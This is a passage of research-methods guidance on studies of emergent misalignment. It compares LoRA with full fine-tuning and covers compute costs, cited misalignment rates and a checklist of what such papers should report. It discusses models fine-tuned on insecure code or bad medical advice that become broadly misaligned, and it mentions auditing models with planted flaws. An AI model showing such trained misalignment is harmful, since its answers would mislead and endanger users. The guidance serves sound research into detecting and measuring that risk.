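Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight needs about 25 GB for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 49 GB for one with 3 billion, before activations. Both fit on one 80 GB card, so the group could compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at these sizes with little extra compute.

However, the two methods can agree in a small model and still diverge in a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt found their tenfold gap at 32 billion weights, and the same comparison at 7 or 14 billion might have given two rates near zero. A small model may lack the shortcut that made the methods diverge, since pushing their 7-billion-weight model towards misalignment barely changed its loss on insecure code. The check is more useful with data that can misalign small models, such as bad medical advice, but it is still weak evidence about larger ones.

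For the study described here, it makes more sense to fully fine-tune the 8-billion-weight model itself. This needs 128 GB of memory before activations, so two 80 GB cards might just be enough, and four would leave more room. Full fine-tuning takes about 1.5 times as much computation as LoRA, which suggests 0.5 to 2 GPU-hours per run, plus the time lost in moving data between cards. Four runs, three on the harmful data at different learning rates and one on its harmless twin, would then take roughly 2 to 8 GPU-hours. That is little enough computation that a paper making claims about fine-tuning in general should include the comparison.

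Full fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion weights needs eight 80 GB cards. Renting them is worthwhile if a different result from full fine-tuning would change the paper's conclusion, especially if the harm in the data is hidden or the misalignment rate changes with rank. Even one run can reveal a large gap. At the rates Drake and Eberstadt found, 800 answers would contain about 27 misaligned ones after LoRA and three after full fine-tuning. A single run with almost no misalignment could still be the result of a bad learning rate, so it also needs the narrow-task test.

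Renting is harder to justify when the group is studying the adapter model itself, as in a test of whether auditors can find a planted flaw. In that case, the group can limit its claim to models trained with adapters.

### What to report

Published guidance covers much of what readers need. Miller asks for the number of questions and a standard error beside each score. Under a checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars include and how they calculated them. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend below zero, which are a real risk with rates of 1% or 2%. Drake and Eberstadt set a good example with a table that lists the model size, number of seeds and sample size behind each main result.

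For an adapter study, a paper should give:

- the exact model, the precision of its weights in training and in testing, and whether the researchers merged the adapter
- the rank, alpha, scaling rule, target modules, batch size and number of steps
- every learning rate tried, with its loss, since Lee and colleagues note that reporting only the best result hides whether the search went far enough
- the number of training examples, the average answer length in the harmful and harmless sets, and whether the two sets share their questions
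- the result of the narrow-task test for every model, including those with no broad misalignment
- the evaluation questions, prompt format, temperature, judge and score thresholds
- the numbers of total, coherent, refused and misaligned answers for each question and seed, which let readers calculate any rate they prefer
- the comparison chosen in advance and the number of others tested
- whether the researchers tried full fine-tuning, and at what model size
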